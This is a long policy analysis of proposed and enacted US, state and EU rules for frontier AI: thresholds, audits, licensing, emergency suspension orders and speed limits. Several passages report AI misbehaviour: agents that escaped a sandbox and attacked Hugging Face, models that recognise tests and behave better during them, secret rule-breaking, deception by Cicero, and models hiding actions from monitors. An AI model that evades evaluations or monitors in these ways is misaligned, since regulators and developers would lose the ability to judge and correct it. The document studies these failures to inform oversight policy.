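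The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Whether Anthropic's Claude qualifies depends on what "automate" means. Claude does not qualify if the word means doing the whole job, because METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training. A definition that includes doing part of the job would easily cover Claude, but it would also cover much older models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CityNews that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

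The sponsors' statements leave it unclear whether the bill covers current frontier models. In their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that account, Reason is right that the bill would outlaw current frontier models. But Casar has said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, a term that often means research without human input. The bill uses the term only once and does not define it.

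"Greatly accelerate" can at least be defined with a number, as Anthropic has done. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's safety policy sets the threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, if automation plausibly explains the increase. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

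A court could still struggle with the measurement. Știrile ProTV reports that METR's best estimate of the acceleration was 1.9 times, just short of a doubling, and METR thought AI might account for about 80% of it. Counting only AI's share of the increase gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. A regulator that needed only plausible evidence could act on these figures, but a prosecutor who had to prove a doubling beyond reasonable doubt would probably fail.

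It would also be hard to say which system had the trait. METR measured the progress of Anthropic as a whole, and the company's researchers work with one another and use several models and a large amount of software.

### Tests that could replace the words

Critics call definitions like these vague, and vagueness can make a criminal law unconstitutional. A regulator can often make such definitions measurable by specifying the task, the comparison, the passing score and who runs the test.

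| Trait | Where a regulator would get stuck | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds humans across most domains | Which people and which domains? | The model beats the median qualified professional on more than half of a published list of tasks |
| Greatly accelerates AI research | How much, and compared with when? | Progress stays at twice the earlier rate for six months, and auditors attribute most of the increase to AI |
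| Gives uplift to weapons design | Is the comparison with a search engine or an expert? | Novices with the model do at least twice as well as novices with only the internet |
| Hacks into computers | Does a simple, known flaw count? | The model takes over a specified network within a fixed budget |
| Deceives humans | Does bluffing in a game count? | The model hides rule-breaking from its supervisor in more than a set share of trials |
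| Modifies its own functions | Does saving notes for later count? | The model changes its own parameters or safeguards without approval |

A literal ban on systems that can deceive people would cover Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the strategy game Diplomacy. Other researchers later documented cases in which it had misled human players. Its language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, and few people regard it as a step towards superintelligence.

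Some of these tests already exist. In 2025 Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Claude Opus 4 would have failed the uplift test in the table more than a year before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Precise wording makes a ban easier to apply without narrowing it.

Developers can also train a model to pass a test if they know what is on it. Congress could list the traits in the statute and let the regulator write the tests, change them and keep some tasks secret. The regulator would then have the same kind of discretion as a secretary who adjusts the compute threshold, and companies would have the same reason to lobby.

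### Matching the line to the duty

A legal threshold needs to be more precise when the consequences of crossing it are more severe. If a model above 10²⁵ FLOP turns out to be harmless, having required its developer to register it wastes only a few hours, but threatening the developer with prison would be much harder to justify. A crude test is therefore acceptable for a light duty such as registration, while a ban needs a precise test and a way to challenge the result.

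This is a reason to use the tests in sequence. Developers would have to notify the regulator before any training run above a compute threshold. The regulator could then measure capabilities during and after training and reserve the strictest rules for models that fail the capability tests. Reports on automated research would help it notice an efficient developer below the compute threshold, whose model it could add individually, as the European Commission can. Such a law would probably have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack from the first step, because its developer would have had to register the training run whether or not it planned a release.

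## Disclosure, audits and licences

A law can require the developers it covers to publish their safety plans, let outsiders check them, or get permission before releasing a model. California and the European Union already require disclosure, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would add assessments by government-licensed evaluators, and Anthropic has proposed letting the government block releases. Whether anyone can test a model properly matters more when a law gives officials more power over it.

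### What developers have to publish

Suppose the developer imagined earlier earns $10 billion a year and begins training its larger model, at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in early 2028. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the developer will already have a safety framework on its website. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects the model's parameters from theft, and how it manages the danger of using the model internally. The developer chooses its own standards, and the law requires it to follow them.

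Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it picks, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models. When it releases a new model, it publishes a report on the model's risks, but it does not need approval for the release. It has 15 days to tell the office about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The office reviews incident reports in confidence. From 2027 it will publish a yearly summary without naming companies.

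Illinois bars a covered company from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee, according to a clause quoted by DLA Piper (2026). This is barely a licence, because officials learn whom to contact but get no say over the model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that from January 2028 the developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has obeyed the law, and publish a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

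In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. It must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires them to send the Commission a report on each model before releasing it. METR (2025) has published a sample framework, based mainly on the code, that developers could adapt. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which US state officials cannot do under their states' frontier AI laws.

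| Law | Main duties apply from | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
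| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum penalty for this developer would be $300 million in Europe and $1 million in California, which the company earns in less than an hour. But *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) points out that three similar state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers run the same models nationwide.

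### Whether developers comply

There is little public evidence so far. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, in what could become the law's first test (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The company's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage in such models, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not used them.

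OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work alone for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because precise commitments make a company easier to sue. A company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. Such changes are common. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, lists five new versions between February and July 2026 in its changelog.

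A larger gap is that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that a reportable incident has to kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so KQED reads the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly covers that kind of test. The bigger obstacle to requiring a report is that deception counts only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

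An earlier version of the bill was broader, but legislators limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly analysis. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has called its failure to cover the hack a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Meanwhile, state attorneys general who wanted answers from OpenAI had to rely on consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

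### Assessments by licensed evaluators

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require any loss of control of a frontier model to be reported within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an auditor each year to confirm that they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether their frameworks are good enough. This second check goes beyond the state laws, which allow a company to comply by following its own framework even if that framework is weak.

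For the $10 billion developer, assuming it spends enough to count as very large, the process would run as follows:

1. *Before training.* It files a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department and pays a fee. Without them, it owes $10,000 a day.
2. *During training and internal use.* The evaluator examines unredacted records, systems and staff. At least every six months, it sends a report to the developer and to a new under secretary of commerce at the same time.
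3. *After each report.* The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the evaluator has another seven to judge the answer. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary with that verdict and publishes a redacted copy of the report.
4. *At release.* It publishes a report on the model, but does not wait for permission.
5. *In an emergency.* If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the work.

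Because the evaluator reports directly to the government, the developer could not redact the findings before officials saw them. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted METR's report before the public saw it. Fines run up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a developer that shut its evaluator out for a year could owe $365 million.

The bill does much less to make a developer act on the evaluator's findings. Its penalties cover offences such as refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government, but they do not expressly cover rejecting the evaluator's advice. The under secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of oversight and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to press companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

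The standard is also open to dispute. The evaluator must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A model with expected benefits of $2 trillion could pass despite a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $1 trillion. People disagree widely about both the expected benefits and the expected losses, and under the bill a private firm would choose which estimates to use on the public's behalf.

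The Foundation for American Innovation defends private evaluators by arguing that they have more expertise and capacity than the government and would compete with one another. Under the bill, the main penalty for a careless evaluator is losing its licence, for instance if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would accept work that could bankrupt them without some protection from lawsuits, but these limits leave evaluators with little to fear if they do a sloppy assessment in good faith.

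The scheme would also start slowly. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an evaluator. The first report could take another six months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the first licence was issued as soon as the rules were ready, that report might not arrive until early 2029. The bill was still in committee in September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

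Two California laws signed on September 9 create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary government credential for evaluators. The laws do not require any developer to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An auditor may not assign anyone to examine work for which that person held material responsibility at the audited company within the previous 12 months. Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing evaluators inside frontier companies.

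### Anthropic's proposal to block releases

*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes mandatory testing for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. Developers would run the tests themselves, publish the results when they released a more capable model, and publish a report on the risks of all their models at least every six months. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted reports, question staff, test the most capable models and publish its own opinion.

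A government agency would then look for four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests three possible safeguards against abuse: the agency might have to go to court for these remedies, developers could appeal quickly, and officials might have no power to act on their own view of the risk.

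In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this plan to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but Anthropic's plan would let a developer release a model on the day it published its tests. The government would have to find a violation and act on it to veto a release, which is a weaker power than licensing.

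The safeguards against abuse would weaken the proposed ban further, because an official who noticed a danger that both the developer and its evaluator had missed might be unable to intervene. The ban also applies only to deployment, so a company could apparently keep using a blocked model for its own research, although it would have to report the risks of internal use. Anthropic, writing a month before the attack on Hugging Face, counted loss of control as a reportable incident only if it caused death or injury. Its rules, like California's, would probably not have covered the attack.

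### How aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants win approval

The United States requires advance permission for several dangerous products. Where development and government review are hard to separate, the times and costs below include both.

| Product and regulator | Time | Cost | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New airliner type, FAA | About 5–9 years | Often more than $10 billion for the whole programme | No major US airline crash between 2009 and 2025, but two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad killed 346 people |
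| New drug, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | About 7–8 years, of which the final review usually takes 8–12 months | A median of about $1 billion, including failures; the application fee was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 | About a third of the drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a notable safety problem |
| New nuclear reactor, Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 4 years for the licence for two reactors at Vogtle, Georgia | More than $30 billion to build both | No known radiation deaths at US commercial plants, but very few new plants since the 1970s |

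The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a manufacturer test its own product for a regulator. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in the plane's two fatal crashes. Like an AI developer that tests its own model, Boeing knew far more about its product than the regulator did.

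Drug approval shows why checks have to continue after release. The studies that won approval for the painkiller Vioxx did not settle whether it raised the risk of heart attacks, and Merck sold it for five years before a trial confirmed that it did. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that 71 of 222 new drugs, about a third, were later withdrawn or became the subject of a serious new warning or a safety alert.

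Nuclear power has been very safe under regulation, but critics think the rules are too burdensome. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing one application for design approval. The licence issued for the Vogtle plant in 2012 was the first to build new American reactors since 1978. Cheap gas and construction problems, as well as licensing, held the industry back. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

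A seven-year approval process would outlast several generations of AI models. A process of a few months would be less disruptive and has a precedent, since OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022. But the FDA can review a drug in under a year only because the company has already run years of trials to agreed standards. Aircraft engineers have such standards too. For example, a wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, but nobody has found a comparable margin for an AI model's behaviour.

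### What a passed test is worth

A model that carries out an attack in a test has proved it can, but a model that fails may have done so only because of the tester's methods. Tests of ability are therefore a better basis for blocking a model than for declaring it safe.

Rare misbehaviour is even easier to miss. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in about one in 23,500 of the test runs the company first reviewed. An evaluator who did 1,000 similar runs would have only about a 4% chance of seeing this even once. A 95% chance would require about 70,000 runs, which may be fewer than a popular model completes in an hour.

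A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did this by detecting the conditions of an official emissions test and turning up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers programmed that software to cheat, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often contain signs such as invented companies or oddly convenient opportunities to misbehave.

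In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In another 2025 study, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained the model o3 not to break rules secretly, and the rate of secret rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made o3 mention more often that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced the rule-breaking, and they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

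A licence that depends on testing protects the public less if dangerous models can recognise the tests and pass by behaving well. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models submitted are dangerous, and that the tests catch 80 of them and wrongly fail 45 of the 900 safe models. Of the 875 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so testing cuts the share of dangerous models from 10% to about 2.3%. If half of those 80 pass by recognising the tests, the tests catch only 40, and 60 of the 915 models that pass are dangerous, or about 6.6%. The public would still be safer than with no licence, but not nearly as safe as people would assume from the official approval.

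A regulator can reduce this problem by relying less on a model's good behaviour. It can examine records of how the model acted during real work inside the company, where there may be fewer signs of a test. It can also check whether the developer's monitors and sandboxes would hold if the model tried to defeat them, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it told models to escape. A licence would then partly certify the containment, which engineers understand better than they understand the model. This approach suits models that run on the developer's own servers, but it offers little protection once someone has downloaded the parameters.

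### The capture objection

Critics also doubt that regulators would stay independent long enough to use good tests. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company has a lot at stake in its industry's rules, so it pays for lobbyists and experts, while its customers each lose only a little from a bad rule and rarely organise against it. Stigler thought industries wanted four things from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products, and help in fixing prices. As an example of a barrier, he noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

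This theory is easy to apply to AI. Expensive tests could keep out new companies, and controls on releasing model parameters could suppress open-weight models, a cheap substitute. A coordinated slowdown would resemble price-fixing, because the leading companies could cut their enormous spending without fear that a rival would overtake them. The American Conservative argues that this is the real attraction for firms with heavy losses. An opinion column in The New Indian Express adds that certificates for advanced models would freeze the ranking of companies when the rule took effect.

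The evaluators may not be independent either. Karpf says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them will eventually apply to join the company. If the company instead pays them competitively, they depend on it for their income. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts.

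The main proposals exempt almost all new companies, although The American Conservative warns that regulation will "strangle new companies in the cradle". Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. That would be a tenth of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, but 0.05% for one with $10 billion. However, the Frontier Act would require the smaller company to have an audit only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so audits would take at most 1.5% of its AI budget. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents this spending test as protection for smaller innovators.

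The June proposal includes a government agency, fines and bans on release, which does not fit Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Karpf makes a stronger point when he objects to letting an AI company design the rules it will have to follow.

The American Conservative says that the evaluator METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. If so, the tie is indirect, since Karnofsky no longer works at the foundation. The article also claims that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, which would be more troubling if true. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help other companies adopt Claude, so a harsh evaluation could hurt Accenture's own sales. The Frontier Act bars a developer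 and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but the government or a court would have to decide whether a partnership like this counts.

The New Indian Express gives an account of regulatory capture, but it also reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March. This is some evidence against capture, because companies do not usually capture a government that is punishing them. It does not rule capture out, since a company in conflict with one department can still shape the rules written by another.

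### Open-weight developers

High thresholds help open-weight developers less. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would judge a model's risk with its safeguards in place. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count its filters and monitoring as safeguards. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so evaluators would have to judge it largely without them and could reach different verdicts on two equally capable models.

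The difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk, but it also helps companies that sell access to closed models and could hurt cybersecurity defenders. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the July attack because Claude's safeguards blocked cybersecurity questions.

The burden falls mainly on whoever trains the original model. Under SB 53, a small company that adapts an open-weight model does not become a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself. But if strict testing led developers to stop publishing strong models, the small company could no longer build on them.

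### Making capture harder

Thresholds can also protect large companies from the rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. A lobbyist could therefore persuade the under secretary to exempt a company by raising them, but only Congress could extend the law to an efficient developer that trained below them.

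A public evaluator would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its own assessor. Anthropic thinks a government agency could eventually do all the evaluation, and Britain's institute already tests frontier models. A public evaluator's staff could still leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies, but a waiting period would slow such moves. Anthropic suggests paying private evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning them at random in high-stakes cases, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one.

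Fees can fund the regulator without a yearly budget fight. Illinois can divide its regulator's costs among the large developers, and the Frontier Act would charge fees to cover registration costs. The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and they now pay for most of its drug reviews. Critics say this makes the agency too eager to please the companies, although a company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug.

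Appeal rights protect a developer from an official who favours its rivals, but the companies with the most lawyers can also use them to delay an order. Anthropic has suggested temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them in time, which would limit the delay.

These measures address much of the objection that safety rules would create a cartel, but they do less to limit the industry's power to weaken rules before they pass. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's law lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies. Its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York made the same cut for a first violation and reduced the maximum for later violations from $30 million to $3 million.

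Stigler's theory explains why companies lobby so hard, but a cartel that wanted to shut out small rivals would have had little reason to fight for smaller fines on large companies. Based on this record, lawmakers have more reason to worry that a law will require too little of the leading developers than that it will drive out their competitors. The Frontier Act still lets each developer choose and pay its own evaluator, which Congress could change before passing the bill.

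## Suspension orders, speed limits, pauses and bans

An audit can uncover a danger without stopping it. In June 2026 the US government used a law meant for exports to take two frontier models off the market within hours. Two bills in Congress would create emergency powers designed for AI. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI, while Sanders and Casar want to freeze advanced AI development and then permanently ban superintelligence.

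### The export order of June 2026

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to share its Mythos and Fable models with any foreign person anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to be sure of complying.

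Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described only verbally a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. This is the company's account, though a US official confirmed the letter to reporters, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

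Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports. The controls had no end date and would last until the department sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The act also bars the usual court challenge to an agency's decision, so a company has to appeal within the department or argue that the order is unconstitutional.

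Two weeks later Lutnick let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, Quartz (2026) reported. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a review of "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled product reaches the wrong people. He also wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

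The order was fast, which matters in an emergency. But Anthropic had to negotiate while its two best models were off the market, without knowing what would satisfy the government. The order controlled who could use the models but left Anthropic free to train new ones, so export law is a poor tool against recursive self-improvement inside an American company. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair process.

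### Shutting down a model after an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their own systems. It covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, if the company sells access to them and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The secretary of homeland security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider a graduated set of responses:

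- slowing the system down, or limiting its users or computing power
- disabling one dangerous ability
- suspending the system or shutting it down
- moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version

Suppose the model that the imagined developer sells starts hiding its actions from a monitor. The developer has 15 days to report this. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, decides that an incident has occurred, and orders a proportionate response, such as disabling the model's access to outside computers while customers keep using it for writing. The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but has to obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not reply within five days, the request counts as denied. The developer can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying an order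 could cost it $20 million a day.

The secretary can issue an order only after an incident, though the incident need not have hurt anyone. It is enough for an AI system to hide from a monitor or resist a shutdown. Requiring an incident gives the secretary something concrete to prove, but it rules out an order based on a frightening test result, because the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion covered the attack on Hugging Face. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A more serious gap is that the bill applies only to technology that a company makes available to others. The model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so the bill probably would not have covered it.

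### Acting before a catastrophe

The Frontier Act, still in committee in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary act before anything has gone wrong, by suspending a model's training, release or internal use or restricting them to certain people or purposes. An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, which would stop a developer from distilling a suspended model into a new one.

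Suppose an evaluator warns that the developer's finished model could help someone build a biological weapon. The process would run as follows:

1. *Provisional order.* The secretary makes a preliminary finding and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.
2. *Hearing.* The developer has 10 days to ask for one. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, has to share the information behind the order, and bears the burden of proof.
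3. *Expiry or final order.* The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue, the secretary has to issue a final order with written reasons, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
4. *Court.* The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it, and the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

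A developer could therefore lose six weeks before any judge considered whether the danger was real. The June export order lasted 18 days, so that dispute could have ended before it reached a court. The developer's main protection is the hearing, but the secretary who issued the order also decides the outcome of the hearing.

The bill's standard of "imminent catastrophic risk" is looser than it sounds. The bill defines it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The disaster itself may be years away as long as the risk of it is present. A secretary could use this wording against almost any model with serious hacking skills. When making the finding, the secretary must apply any methods they have published for judging the danger, but the emergency provisions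 don't require them to publish any.

The bill would protect developers from improvised orders, because it would be the only law under which any official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still restrict a model under export law by giving a different reason. Lutnick's stated reason was diversion, so the bill probably would not have prevented his letter.

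| | June export order | AI Kill Switch Act | Frontier Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Required finding | A national security concern | An incident has occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| What the government can stop | Sharing with foreign nationals | Use of a system the company sells | Training, release and internal use |
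| Time limit | None | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| First appeal | Within the Commerce Department | Answer within five days | Decision within 30 days |
| Court review | Very limited | Available at once | Only after a final order, except on constitutional claims |

The best features of the two bills are compatible. Congress could keep the Frontier Act's authority over training and internal use, along with its expiry dates, and let a judge review a provisional order within days. It could also require the secretary to publish the methods for judging danger before using the power, except in a true emergency.

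### Amodei's five principles

An emergency order applies to one developer at a time. In November Amodei outlined a law that would slow all the frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

- *Risk assessments.* A company assesses a new frontier model whenever it begins training it or using it internally, and reports serious incidents.
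- *Testing and audits.* Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company has to admit them.
- *A speed limit.* A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- *Pacing.* Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

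Amodei's outline would let regulators block training and internal use as well as releases, which closes the main gap in Anthropic's June proposal. But it gives no capability thresholds and leaves the agency to set the hardest numbers.

Zvi supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that a reluctant company could not game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate one for its own decisions. Lifland wants regulators to be able to block dangerous models, but expects bitter disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap would not require regulators to judge whether a particular model is safe, but it would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research.

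### What a waiting period does

Under this speed limit, the imagined developer could still sell its second model and begin training the third on schedule. But its researchers would have to keep using the older model for 60 to 90 days, compared with 14 days under Anthropic's own rule.

The rule slows companies more when AI tools are improving faster. If AI tools double the speed of research every six months, researchers whose tools are always 90 days out of date would work at about 71% of full speed, since 2^(−90/182) ≈ 0.71. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, they would work at about 95%.

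Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He calls this a good first step. But his forecast generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release ten small upgrades without ever having to wait.

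A company could also have the restricted model write training examples for an older one, then do its research with the improved older model. It could describe capability work as safety work. A better method for checking a model's reasoning, for example, might make the model both safer and more capable. A law would need to cover models that learn from the restricted one, count small upgrades together, and let an outsider decide whether disputed projects are safety or capability work.

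### Measuring the speed of self-improvement

A lawmaker might prefer to limit the result directly, for instance by capping the share of AI research that AI may do. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, so it would have crossed a 25% limit that summer.

But this share does not measure how much Claude speeds up the work. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and contributed nothing else, the whole process would have been at most about 1.35 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.26)). METR's findings imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Both estimates are rough and may not cover the same work, but the gap suggests that much of Claude's effect comes from helping with projects that people still lead, which a cap on AI-led work would not limit.

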